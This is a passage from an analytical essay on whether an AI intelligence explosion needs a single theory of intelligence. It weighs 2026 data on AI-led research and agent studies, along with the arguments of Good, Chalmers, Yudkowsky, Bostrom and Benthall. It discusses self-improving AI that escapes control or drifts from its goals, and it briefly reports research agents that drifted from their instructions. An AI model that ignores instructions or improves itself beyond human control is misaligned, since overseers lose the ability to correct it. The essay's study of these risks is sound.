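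People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, raised this problem in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic agrees that the true gain was probably somewhat less than fourfold. It also says that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

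In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads". It uses a scale from the research nonprofit Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 can do large parts of a task under close direction, and AI at AL4, the level Anthropic calls leading, can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

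Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. (*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, in The Business Times, puts the starting figure at 1% in March.) More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records, and said in its September post that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Later figures may be easier to check because Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators see its internal systems and data (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

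Research doesn't necessarily get faster when an AI leads a larger share of the work. Suppose a laboratory's staff do 74 tasks a month, and Claude then leads 26 more that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude leads 26% of the work, but the original 74 tasks take as long as before. Some of Claude's work at Anthropic is like this. In April 2026 it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, which is presumably why nobody had.

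OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

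The figures for merged code, staff productivity and AI-led work mostly measure how much AI does and how quickly. Their only bearing on the need for a theory is that AI systems are helping to build more capable successors without having been given a theory of intelligence. But people still choose the direction of the research, so a sceptic can say that human judgement is making up for the missing theory. Testing this requires giving AI systems a whole research question and seeing how far they get.

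### Research with a score and research without one

Anthropic tried this in April 2026 on an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. For example, the weak model might get 60% of some questions right, while the strong model would get 80% right if it trained on correct answers. The aim is to train the strong model using only the weak model's answers and get as close to 80% as possible. A method that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap between 60% and 80%.

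Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of combined work, many more hours than two people can work in a week. The agents did a good deal more than tune somebody else's idea, since they proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared what they found. People chose the problem and how to score it, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models. Still, the agents found a much better training method for this problem without any general theory of intelligence.

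*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on research with no score to improve. The researchers behind two unpublished papers, both submitted to the leading AI conference NeurIPS, supplied their central research questions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to tell when the data a model is working on has drifted away from the data it learned from. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and access to graphics chips for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, and the researchers who had supplied the questions graded the result.

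They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and the researchers had to fix only one software bug. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But the agents tested them on small data sets that were artificial or hand-picked, and gave up on an idea as soon as its results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried several ways to detect drifting data and failed. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work, a conclusion one reviewer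 called "a huge leap".

The agents used AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

These results look much like what a defender of the necessity premise would expect, with agents that lack a theory managing the engineering but failing at the conceptual work. Kirgis and colleagues identify five causes of failure. Two of them, poor judgement about what makes research worth publishing and a lack of creativity when experiments fail, are plainly conceptual. The agents' reluctance to abandon an approach and start again is partly conceptual. But the agents also managed their time and money badly, and gradually stopped following instructions as basic as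 the page limit. The coauthors disagree about whether the main problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or sticking to early conclusions.

A bigger problem for the defender is that the human authors had no general theory of intelligence either, yet they got much further with the same questions. So whatever the agents lacked, people can have it without the theory.

The result supports the access premise more strongly. Discovering a general theory of intelligence would probably require rethinking the question several times and abandoning many dead ends, and these agents did both badly. But the finding is only about particular models in mid-2026. Kirgis and colleagues reran one of the questions with another leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures, but they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's abilities in AI research.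 The study also used only two questions, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and the core team acknowledges that some of its members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

Feedback is probably the main reason the agents did so much better in Anthropic's project. Those agents could measure how much of the gap they had recovered, so they could tell a good idea from a bad one by trying it. The agents writing papers had only reviews to guide them. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might eventually provide a comparable measure, because a laboratory could train agents to write papers that the reviewers would accept. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the agents' reviewer would recognise a good one.

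### Whether the gains compound

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham and his colleagues estimate how strongly improvements in AI now feed back into AI research. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. One point is the gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

The calculation has three parts:

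1. Better methods make AI more capable. Halving the computing power needed for a given result is worth about 4.5 points.
2. More capable AI makes research more productive, by some unknown percentage per point.
3. More research produces better methods. Research effort and the efficiency of methods have both roughly tripled each year, so the returns to research, r, are about 1.

If r is 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep up the pace, so a gain of 4.5 points in capability has to make research about twice as productive. The paper's threshold is therefore roughly 15% per point.

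Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point of improvement in AI models has actually raised researchers' productivity by about 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 is 16 points better. If AI now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as they said in the survey, then each of those points added about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so if laboratories stopped adding people and computers, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last.

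The estimate depends heavily on the survey figure, which is very likely too high, according to the paper. METR surveyed a wider group of technical workers and got answers between 1.4 and 2 times. The table shows what each figure would imply.

| Productivity gain from 16 points | Gain per point | How many times stronger the feedback would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 7.3 |
| 2 times | 4% | 3.6 |
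| 4 times | 9% | 1.8 |

Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimates that the feedback would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The lowest survey answer leads to an estimate in the same range. Naam still expects AI to progress very fast compared with other technologies, and he points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had no effect on productivity and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those last eight would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point probably is increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Correcting other errors would lower the estimate. Making people four times as productive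 doesn't quadruple research effort, because research also needs computing power for experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and methods are not improving that fast, then r is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

Naam also looked for acceleration in the companies' own data, and a later essay on the same blog, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises his findings. OpenAI's data suggested to him that AI could still automate only short stretches of the research process, and he saw no sign yet that AI progress was speeding up. The essay also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that an explosion is unlikely but think progress has accelerated, with each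 step requiring more resources than the last.

The evidence about acceleration was changing quickly by the end of 2026. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration. METR later studied Anthropic's unpublished data and concluded that progress there had sped up in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Its analysis relies on Anthropic's private measure of capability, so outsiders can't check much of it. According to Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Anthropic had acknowledged by November that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. Woodhouse thinks this would largely meet the company's own definition of recursive self-improvement.

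Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress. Suppose each improvement that comes from new staff and chips leads, through better AI, to a second improvement half as large, which leads to a third half as large as the second, and so on. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without the feedback, but it doesn't keep accelerating, and it would slow down if the supply of staff and chips stopped growing. In Burtsev's model, the ratio of each improvement to the previous one would still be below one. The 9% estimate implies feedback of about this strength.

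These measurements concern speed, so they can't show whether the lack of a theory is limiting the feedback. At Anthropic, people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, which alone could weaken the feedback. So could a shortage of chips. But if the feedback crossed the threshold and stayed above it, that would be strong evidence against the necessity premise, because AI systems would be making each other better at an increasing rate with no theory to guide them.

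Even then, the improvement might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and think the first kind could improve rapidly without the second. They also expect progress to come in bursts. For instance, if a program uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast, and further progress has to come from somewhere else. Improvements that are easy to test could also run out, leaving harder ones such as a new design for the whole network.

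The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about AI research, which he compares with mathematics in a passage quoted in the essay about Naam's arguments. He says that in about three years, AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems. He thinks both fields have many fairly easy discoveries left for anyone persistent enough. Anthropic similarly argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer are years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up most AI research even if it never learned to choose good problems.

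If the necessity premise is true, AI systems should keep getting better at speeding up code and tuning training methods, but make little progress on questions like those Kirgis and colleagues set. Poor feedback could produce the same pattern, so a single failure is weak evidence. Failure across several generations of models, despite better ways to judge their work, would be much stronger evidence. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models and more papers.

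## Which arguments for self-improvement need a single theory

The lack of a single general theory of intelligence would defeat only the arguments for recursive self-improvement that rely on one. Such a "theory" could mean a measurable quantity, a mechanism, a scientific explanation or a mathematical ideal. Most of the well-known arguments need at most a measurable quantity, which often needn't be intelligence.

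### What Good's machine has to be good at

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad thinks the most natural reading of Good's argument assumes one unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies to machines. But Good's argument requires only a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so nobody has to combine them into a single score.

The argument also uses only one of those activities, designing machines. A machine that was brilliant at designing machines but could do nothing else would start the same process, as long as the machines it designed were even better designers.

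Good takes that proviso for granted. An audience member at one of Chalmers's talks showed why it matters with a parody, which Chalmers retells in his 2012 reply to critics. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers points out that we may not be able to train a superteacher. And a teacher who is 10% better might not produce pupils who teach 10% better, because human brains have limits.

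Machine design may be different, since a designer can change the machine's "brain", while a teacher has to work with the one the pupil already has. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't establish the conclusion. Whether better designers of machines produce better designers has to be tested, and researchers can do that by measuring AI research, without a theory of intelligence.

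Good wrote that people would need to understand the human brain, human thought or both better to design the first ultraintelligent machine, but he didn't expect that understanding to be complete. He expected his own subassembly theory to explain only part of the machine's behaviour. An artificial neural network would largely handle the meanings of words if its designers chose the right settings, which they would do by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later machines, and Good declined to guess what principles they would use.

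So Good accepted a mild form of the necessity premise for the first machine but did not claim it for later ones. Even the mild form may have been too strong. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would have to handle ordinary language very well, and language models already do.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with separate premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

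1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise makes an exception for "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

He has two main arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it much faster. Neither argument requires a general theory of intelligence, since people can simulate a brain without one and evolution produced intelligence without one.

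In response to Chalmers, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Anyone who wonders how easily intelligence evolves must live somewhere that it did, whether that happens on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion. Our existence is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a blind search will find intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom think octopuses are better evidence, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours and we could have existed without it. Chalmers agreed that the evolutionary argument should play only a secondary role.

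For the second premise, Chalmers relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He says human reproduction is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it doesn't give us more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, since after a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same brain. But he thinks programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are all extendible, and that at least one of them can probably produce AI.

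An extendible method is, by definition, one that people can extend to get something more intelligent. The argument's only substantial claim is that some method of reaching human-level intelligence will be extendible.

For years, developers made language models better at most things by using bigger networks and more text, which is about as extendible as a method can be. But a network that only learns to predict human writing is like a brain emulation in one respect, because even a perfect imitation of what people write may be no better than the original. Developers can get past this by also training models on problems whose answers a program can check. That is a different method, so the first one may not have been enough.

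Chalmers's argument doesn't assume that one mechanism underlies intelligence at every level. In his reply, he says that no single extendible method is likely to lead all the way from AI to AI++. A method has to be extendible only far enough to get past human level, and he expects the more intelligent systems to find new methods after that.

Chalmers also answered a sceptic, the engineer Igor Aleksander, whose view was very close to the necessity premise. Aleksander had argued that designing a system more intelligent than people would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of human thought. Chalmers replied that people could emulate a brain first and understand it later by experimenting on the emulation. Machine learning and artificial evolution might also reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one, in which case knowledge of human thought would be irrelevant.

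### An explosion without intelligence

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, the process can stall. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, which designs one that is 5% more intelligent, with the percentage halving each time. Even if this continued forever, no machine would be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

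As stated, the thesis requires a measure of intelligence. Chalmers knew that many people doubt there is one, so he restated the argument using two other capacities:

- *G* is a capacity that amplifies itself. Systems with more of it can create systems that have proportionately more of it. His example is programming ability.
- *H* is a capacity we care about, such as some kind of reasoning, that rises when *G* rises far enough.

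If people can create a system with more *G* than they have, then *G* will explode unless something interferes, and *H* will explode with it. For example, if each generation has 10% more *G* than the last, *G* will be a hundred times higher after 49 generations. *H* may rise more slowly. If a hundredfold increase in *H* requires a thousandfold increase in *G*, *H* will take 73 generations to rise that much.

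The restatement removes the need for a single quantity called intelligence, but it still needs a scale for *G*, and the choice of scale matters. Suppose four machines, each designed by the one before, score 10, 20, 40 and 80 on a programming test. The second machine is twice as good as the first and designs a machine twice as good as the one the first designs, and the same is true at the next step, so Chalmers's condition holds. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same scores are about 3.3, 4.3, 5.3 and 6.3. The second machine is now 1.30 times as good as the first, but the machine it designs is only 1.23 times as good as the one the first designs. The condition fails, even though the machines are the same and keep improving. Chalmers noticed this problem in his original version and asked for a measure that fits our intuitions about intelligence. A quantity with a natural scale, such as how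 long a research project takes, is easier to use.

Thorstad raises a different objection, to Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person and argued that a fairly small difference in design ability led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems, so Chalmers has switched from talking about intelligence to talking about design ability.

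The second part of this reply is a stronger objection to the version that uses intelligence than to the version that uses *G*. If design ability and intelligence can vary separately, a proponent should track design ability. But Thorstad anticipates that response. It isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small, so the example doesn't show that design ability amplifies itself. Evidence for that has to come from AI systems that do AI research, where the feedback has so far probably been too weak to sustain itself.

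*H* raises the question of correlation again, because a system could become superb at programming and remain poor at diplomacy. Chalmers replies that *G* only has to be correlated with the ability to create systems that have *H*, not with *H* itself. In his example, good designers are not especially happy, but better designers might be better at making happy systems. Similarly, the programmers who built Stockfish didn't need to be especially good at chess. The argument therefore depends much less on a general factor in test scores, though nobody knows how many abilities good programmers can build into a machine.

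Chalmers's argument may need something closer to a theory at one point. Small improvements can lead to a design that no further small change would improve, like a climber who reaches the top of a hill and can't see the mountain behind it. He thinks getting stuck like this is unlikely because a mind can be improved in so many directions, but he adds that designers can also do "hill-leaping", where they spot a promising but quite different design and go straight to it. To do this, a designer must have some idea of why the new design would work. That idea can be quite limited, though, like Watt's explanation of why Newcomen's engine wasted steam. And as the Darwin Gödel Machine showed, a search that keeps its mediocre designs can get through at least slightly worse designs to better ones without knowing in advance what it will find.

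### Yudkowsky against the single principle

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) argued for self-improving AI while attacking the belief in a simple theory of intelligence. He wrote that intelligence is "the complex expression of a complex set of principles", and blamed AI's earlier failures on the search for a single essence of intelligence. Sceptics might not expect this view from a proponent of recursive self-improvement, since proponents often talk about intelligence as if it were one thing.

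He called this search "physics envy". Physicists win Nobel Prizes for finding a simple layer beneath complicated events, but AI researchers already know that the bottom layer of their systems is ones and zeros. Knowing that doesn't help them build a mind, just as knowing that bicycles are made of atoms doesn't help anyone build a bicycle. He thought a mind was more like a body, whose organs do different jobs and depend on one another, so that removing the heart kills the person rather than making them slightly less efficient.

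His case for self-improvement is an early form of the feedback argument he later used against Hanson. He calls self-improvement weak when knowledge builds up but the brains that acquire it stay the same, and strong when the gains also improve whatever produces them. For example, an AI system that has rewritten part of its own code may improve that part again once it is more capable. This could happen whether the system is built on one principle or many.

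He did expect an advanced system to develop a kind of theory. He describes four stages in an AI's understanding of its own code:

1. It can rearrange code without changing the method the code carries out.
2. It can replace one method with another that serves the same purpose.
3. It can connect simple measurements, such as how quickly it recalls a concept, to particular methods, and so invent and test new ones.
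4. It has a concept of intelligence as the product of the whole system, and can trace that concept down through its own thinking to the code.

The third stage is close to empirical search. The fourth requires a scientific explanation, though that explanation might cover only one particular mind and could be very long. Yudkowsky warned that developers could not start with an unintelligent core and rely on self-improvement to do the rest, because human programmers would make nearly all the early progress.

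AI developers have not followed his plan. He expected people to design specialised subsystems, and he regarded neural networks as tools that anyone could train on many problems but no substitute for a complete mind. Fairly uniform networks have turned out to be far more capable than that view implied. His later appeal to AlphaGo Zero's simple design suggests that he became more sympathetic to simplicity, but his argument about feedback is the same whichever view is right.

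### Bostrom's fraction

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expresses the argument as an equation. The rate at which a system's intelligence increases equals "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", how strongly it resists improvement. If a system works on improving itself, optimization power rises with its intelligence.

Growth from this point depends on recalcitrance. Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 10, and its optimization power always equals its intelligence. If its recalcitrance stays at 10, its intelligence grows by 10% a month, compounded continuously, and reaches about 220,000 after 100 months. If its recalcitrance also starts at 10 but always equals its intelligence, it gains one unit a month and reaches only 110 in the same time.

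In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) makes this point with a more general formula. He also complains that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way and gives no units for the other two quantities. The criticism is fair, because the fraction can't predict anything without units. But Benthall also shows how to repair the argument. Only the abilities that help a superintelligent system increase its intelligence matter to the explosion, so a proponent can replace "intelligence" with success at a narrower set of tasks and study how quickly each task gets harder.

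Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance don't involve a theory of intelligence either. According to Thorstad, Bostrom argues that the first brain emulation could run faster once people had simplified its neural details, that an AI trained on a small collection of text could go on to absorb the whole Library of Congress, and that people could give the system more or faster hardware. Thorstad replies that these improvements are plausible but that Bostrom gives no reason to think they would be large and sustained enough for an explosion. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress and that it has helped us only to a limited extent. This objection concerns diminishing returns, and it would be just as strong if we had a complete theory of intelligence.

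The current argument from automating AI research goes further than Benthall's repair. It treats AI research as a collection of tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI systems do enough of these tasks well enough, research speeds up and better systems arrive sooner. The argument requires only a way to tell whether research is getting faster. It could still fail because of a chip shortage, or because AI systems remain bad at choosing research problems, but neither failure would depend on whether intelligence is one thing.

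### One decisive insight

Some versions of the argument depend on a compact theory. Steven Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff because he thinks there is a simple core of intelligence that nobody has found. Robin Hanson doubts there will be such a takeoff because he doubts that the core exists. If it doesn't, nobody can gain an overwhelming lead by discovering it.

Some statements are easily mistaken for this view. The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would "require new insight" and that faster chips would not solve. "New insight" could mean one insight or several hundred, arriving over decades in different countries. We would expect an explosion that was both sudden and local only if a single insight, or a very few, made most of the difference.

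This version assumes that a compact mechanism exists, but not that anyone has to understand it. Someone could find a new learning algorithm by trial and error and see that it worked astonishingly well without knowing why.

### Proof that a successor is safe

A system might also need a theory to keep its goals. One that rewrites itself thousands of times could gradually lose the goals its designers wanted it to have, or damage an ability it rarely uses. Tests would catch some of these changes, but a proof could cover situations nobody had thought to test. Good set a similar condition when he wrote that his machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

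A proof requires an exact statement of the goals, the new system and the environment it will act in. Such a statement is most like a theory in the sense of a mathematical ideal, because it sets a precise standard for good behaviour. The Gödel machine is the best-known design that relies on proof, and Chalmers found it worrying that attempts to build one lagged so far behind the theory.

Even if someone supplies all the axioms, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 poses a further obstacle.

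Imagine a cautious system, A, that takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. A wants to build a faster system, B, which uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. A can't work out in advance everything that B will do, since otherwise it would hardly need B. It therefore has to reason in general terms:

1. B will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever B proves is true.
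3. So whatever B does will be safe.

The second step fails because B has the same axioms as A, so A would have to prove that everything provable from its own axioms is true. Löb's theorem rules this out for any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Such axioms can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements S that they can already prove.

For example, suppose A could prove that if its axioms prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, its axioms would then prove 0 = 1, so they would be inconsistent. Therefore, if A's axioms are consistent, A can't prove even this modest claim about its own reliability.

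An AI system A can trust its successor B's proof that an action is safe only if A could have proved the same thing directly. That defeats the purpose of building a successor whose actions A can't foresee.

A could give B weaker axioms, because a system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is reliable. But B would then have to give its own successor even weaker axioms. If A starts with ten extra layers of axioms, each of which lets a system prove the layers below reliable, the tenth successor will have none left. Samuel Alexander's argument about machines that know one another to be truthful leads to a similar descending series. Researchers have found partial ways around the problem, including systems that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and can come to trust their own future judgements without proving that those judgements will be right.

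Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its successor, not how capable the successor can be. AI companies train new models without proving that they will be safe, and the theorem doesn't prevent an AI system from doing the same. If the theory needed for such proofs doesn't exist, self-improvement could continue without any proof that later systems still had the original goals, so the lack of a theory wouldn't necessarily keep AI under control.

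### A theory that sets a limit

A single general theory might also count against an intelligence explosion, by showing that there is a limit that machines will soon reach. Benthall argues along these lines that getting more intelligent in any field partly means getting better at prediction, so if prediction is very hard to improve, a system can't set off an explosion by itself.

He uses Bayes' theorem as a general account of prediction:

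P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here H is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data, and P(H | D) is its probability afterwards. P(D | H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is the probability of the data taking all the hypotheses into account.

Suppose 1% of the parts from a factory are faulty, and a test flags every faulty part along with one in eight of the good ones. The chance that a flagged part is faulty is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.125), or about 7.5%. A cleverer program can't improve on that answer with the same information. To do better it needs more data, such as a second, independent test with the same error rate. If that also flags the part, the chance rises to about 39%.

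Benthall lists four ways to improve a predictor and asks what limits each:

| What the system improves | Limit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | It can't be better than perfect |
| Speed of the calculation | The hardware |
| Prior | The system has no intelligent way to change it, since it is whatever the system believes before learning from data |
| Data | None in principle, but the system has to get data from the world |

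He concludes that a system can't get far by improving its own algorithms. It needs better hardware and more data, and if these become harder to get as the system improves, its progress will slow. He thinks people should worry less about an intelligence explosion and more about who can store and use data.

The limits are real, but Benthall doesn't show that today's systems are near them. The perfect calculation takes one line in the factory example, but with a rich enough set of hypotheses it can take more computing power than anyone will ever have, or be impossible for any computer, as with AIXI. Practical systems use crude approximations, which may be very far from the ideal. Better algorithms have already cut the computing power that language models need by a large factor.

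His argument about the prior is also weaker for a series of systems than for a single one. A system can't use data to choose the beliefs it had before it saw any data, but it can design a successor that starts with what it has learned. AI developers do something similar when they choose a network design that has worked well on earlier problems. Reusing earlier lessons doesn't create new information about the world, but it can make later learning much faster.

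Some subjects don't require outside data. The rules of Go determine which moves are best, so AlphaGo Zero needed only calculation to improve. The same is true of much of mathematics and some programming, but not of most biology. AI research is in between, since a system can generate results by running experiments on computers it already has, but each experiment uses computing power.

Benthall grants that his argument isn't decisive. Unusually for a sceptic, he relies on a compact, general account of part of intelligence. Someone who denies that any such account exists can't also adopt his limits without finding another argument for them.

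The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that ordinary AI can't lead to AI++, because an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a higher class, one that solves problems no ordinary computer can solve. Chalmers replied that if human brains are equivalent to ordinary computers, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class. That class could also include systems as far above Einstein in intelligence as he is above mice.

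### The arguments compared

| Argument | Theory it assumes | What remains if there is no such theory |
|---|---|---|
| Good: machines that design machines | Enough understanding of the brain or of thought to build the first machine | All of it, if people can build the first machine by trial and error |
| Chalmers, first version | A measure of intelligence | His version without intelligence |
| Chalmers, without intelligence | A scale for one self-amplifying capacity, such as programming | A case based on how quickly research gets done |
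| Yudkowsky in 2002 | Many principles, and no single one | All of it |
| Bostrom | A measure of intelligence | The same fraction, with skill at AI research in place of intelligence |
| Automating AI research | None | All of it |
| One decisive insight | A compact mechanism | A more gradual explosion, or one shared among several projects |
| Self-modification with proof | An exact account of the goals, the system and its surroundings | Self-modification checked by tests, with no guarantee |
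| Benthall, against an explosion | A general account of prediction | Limits from hardware, data and diminishing returns |
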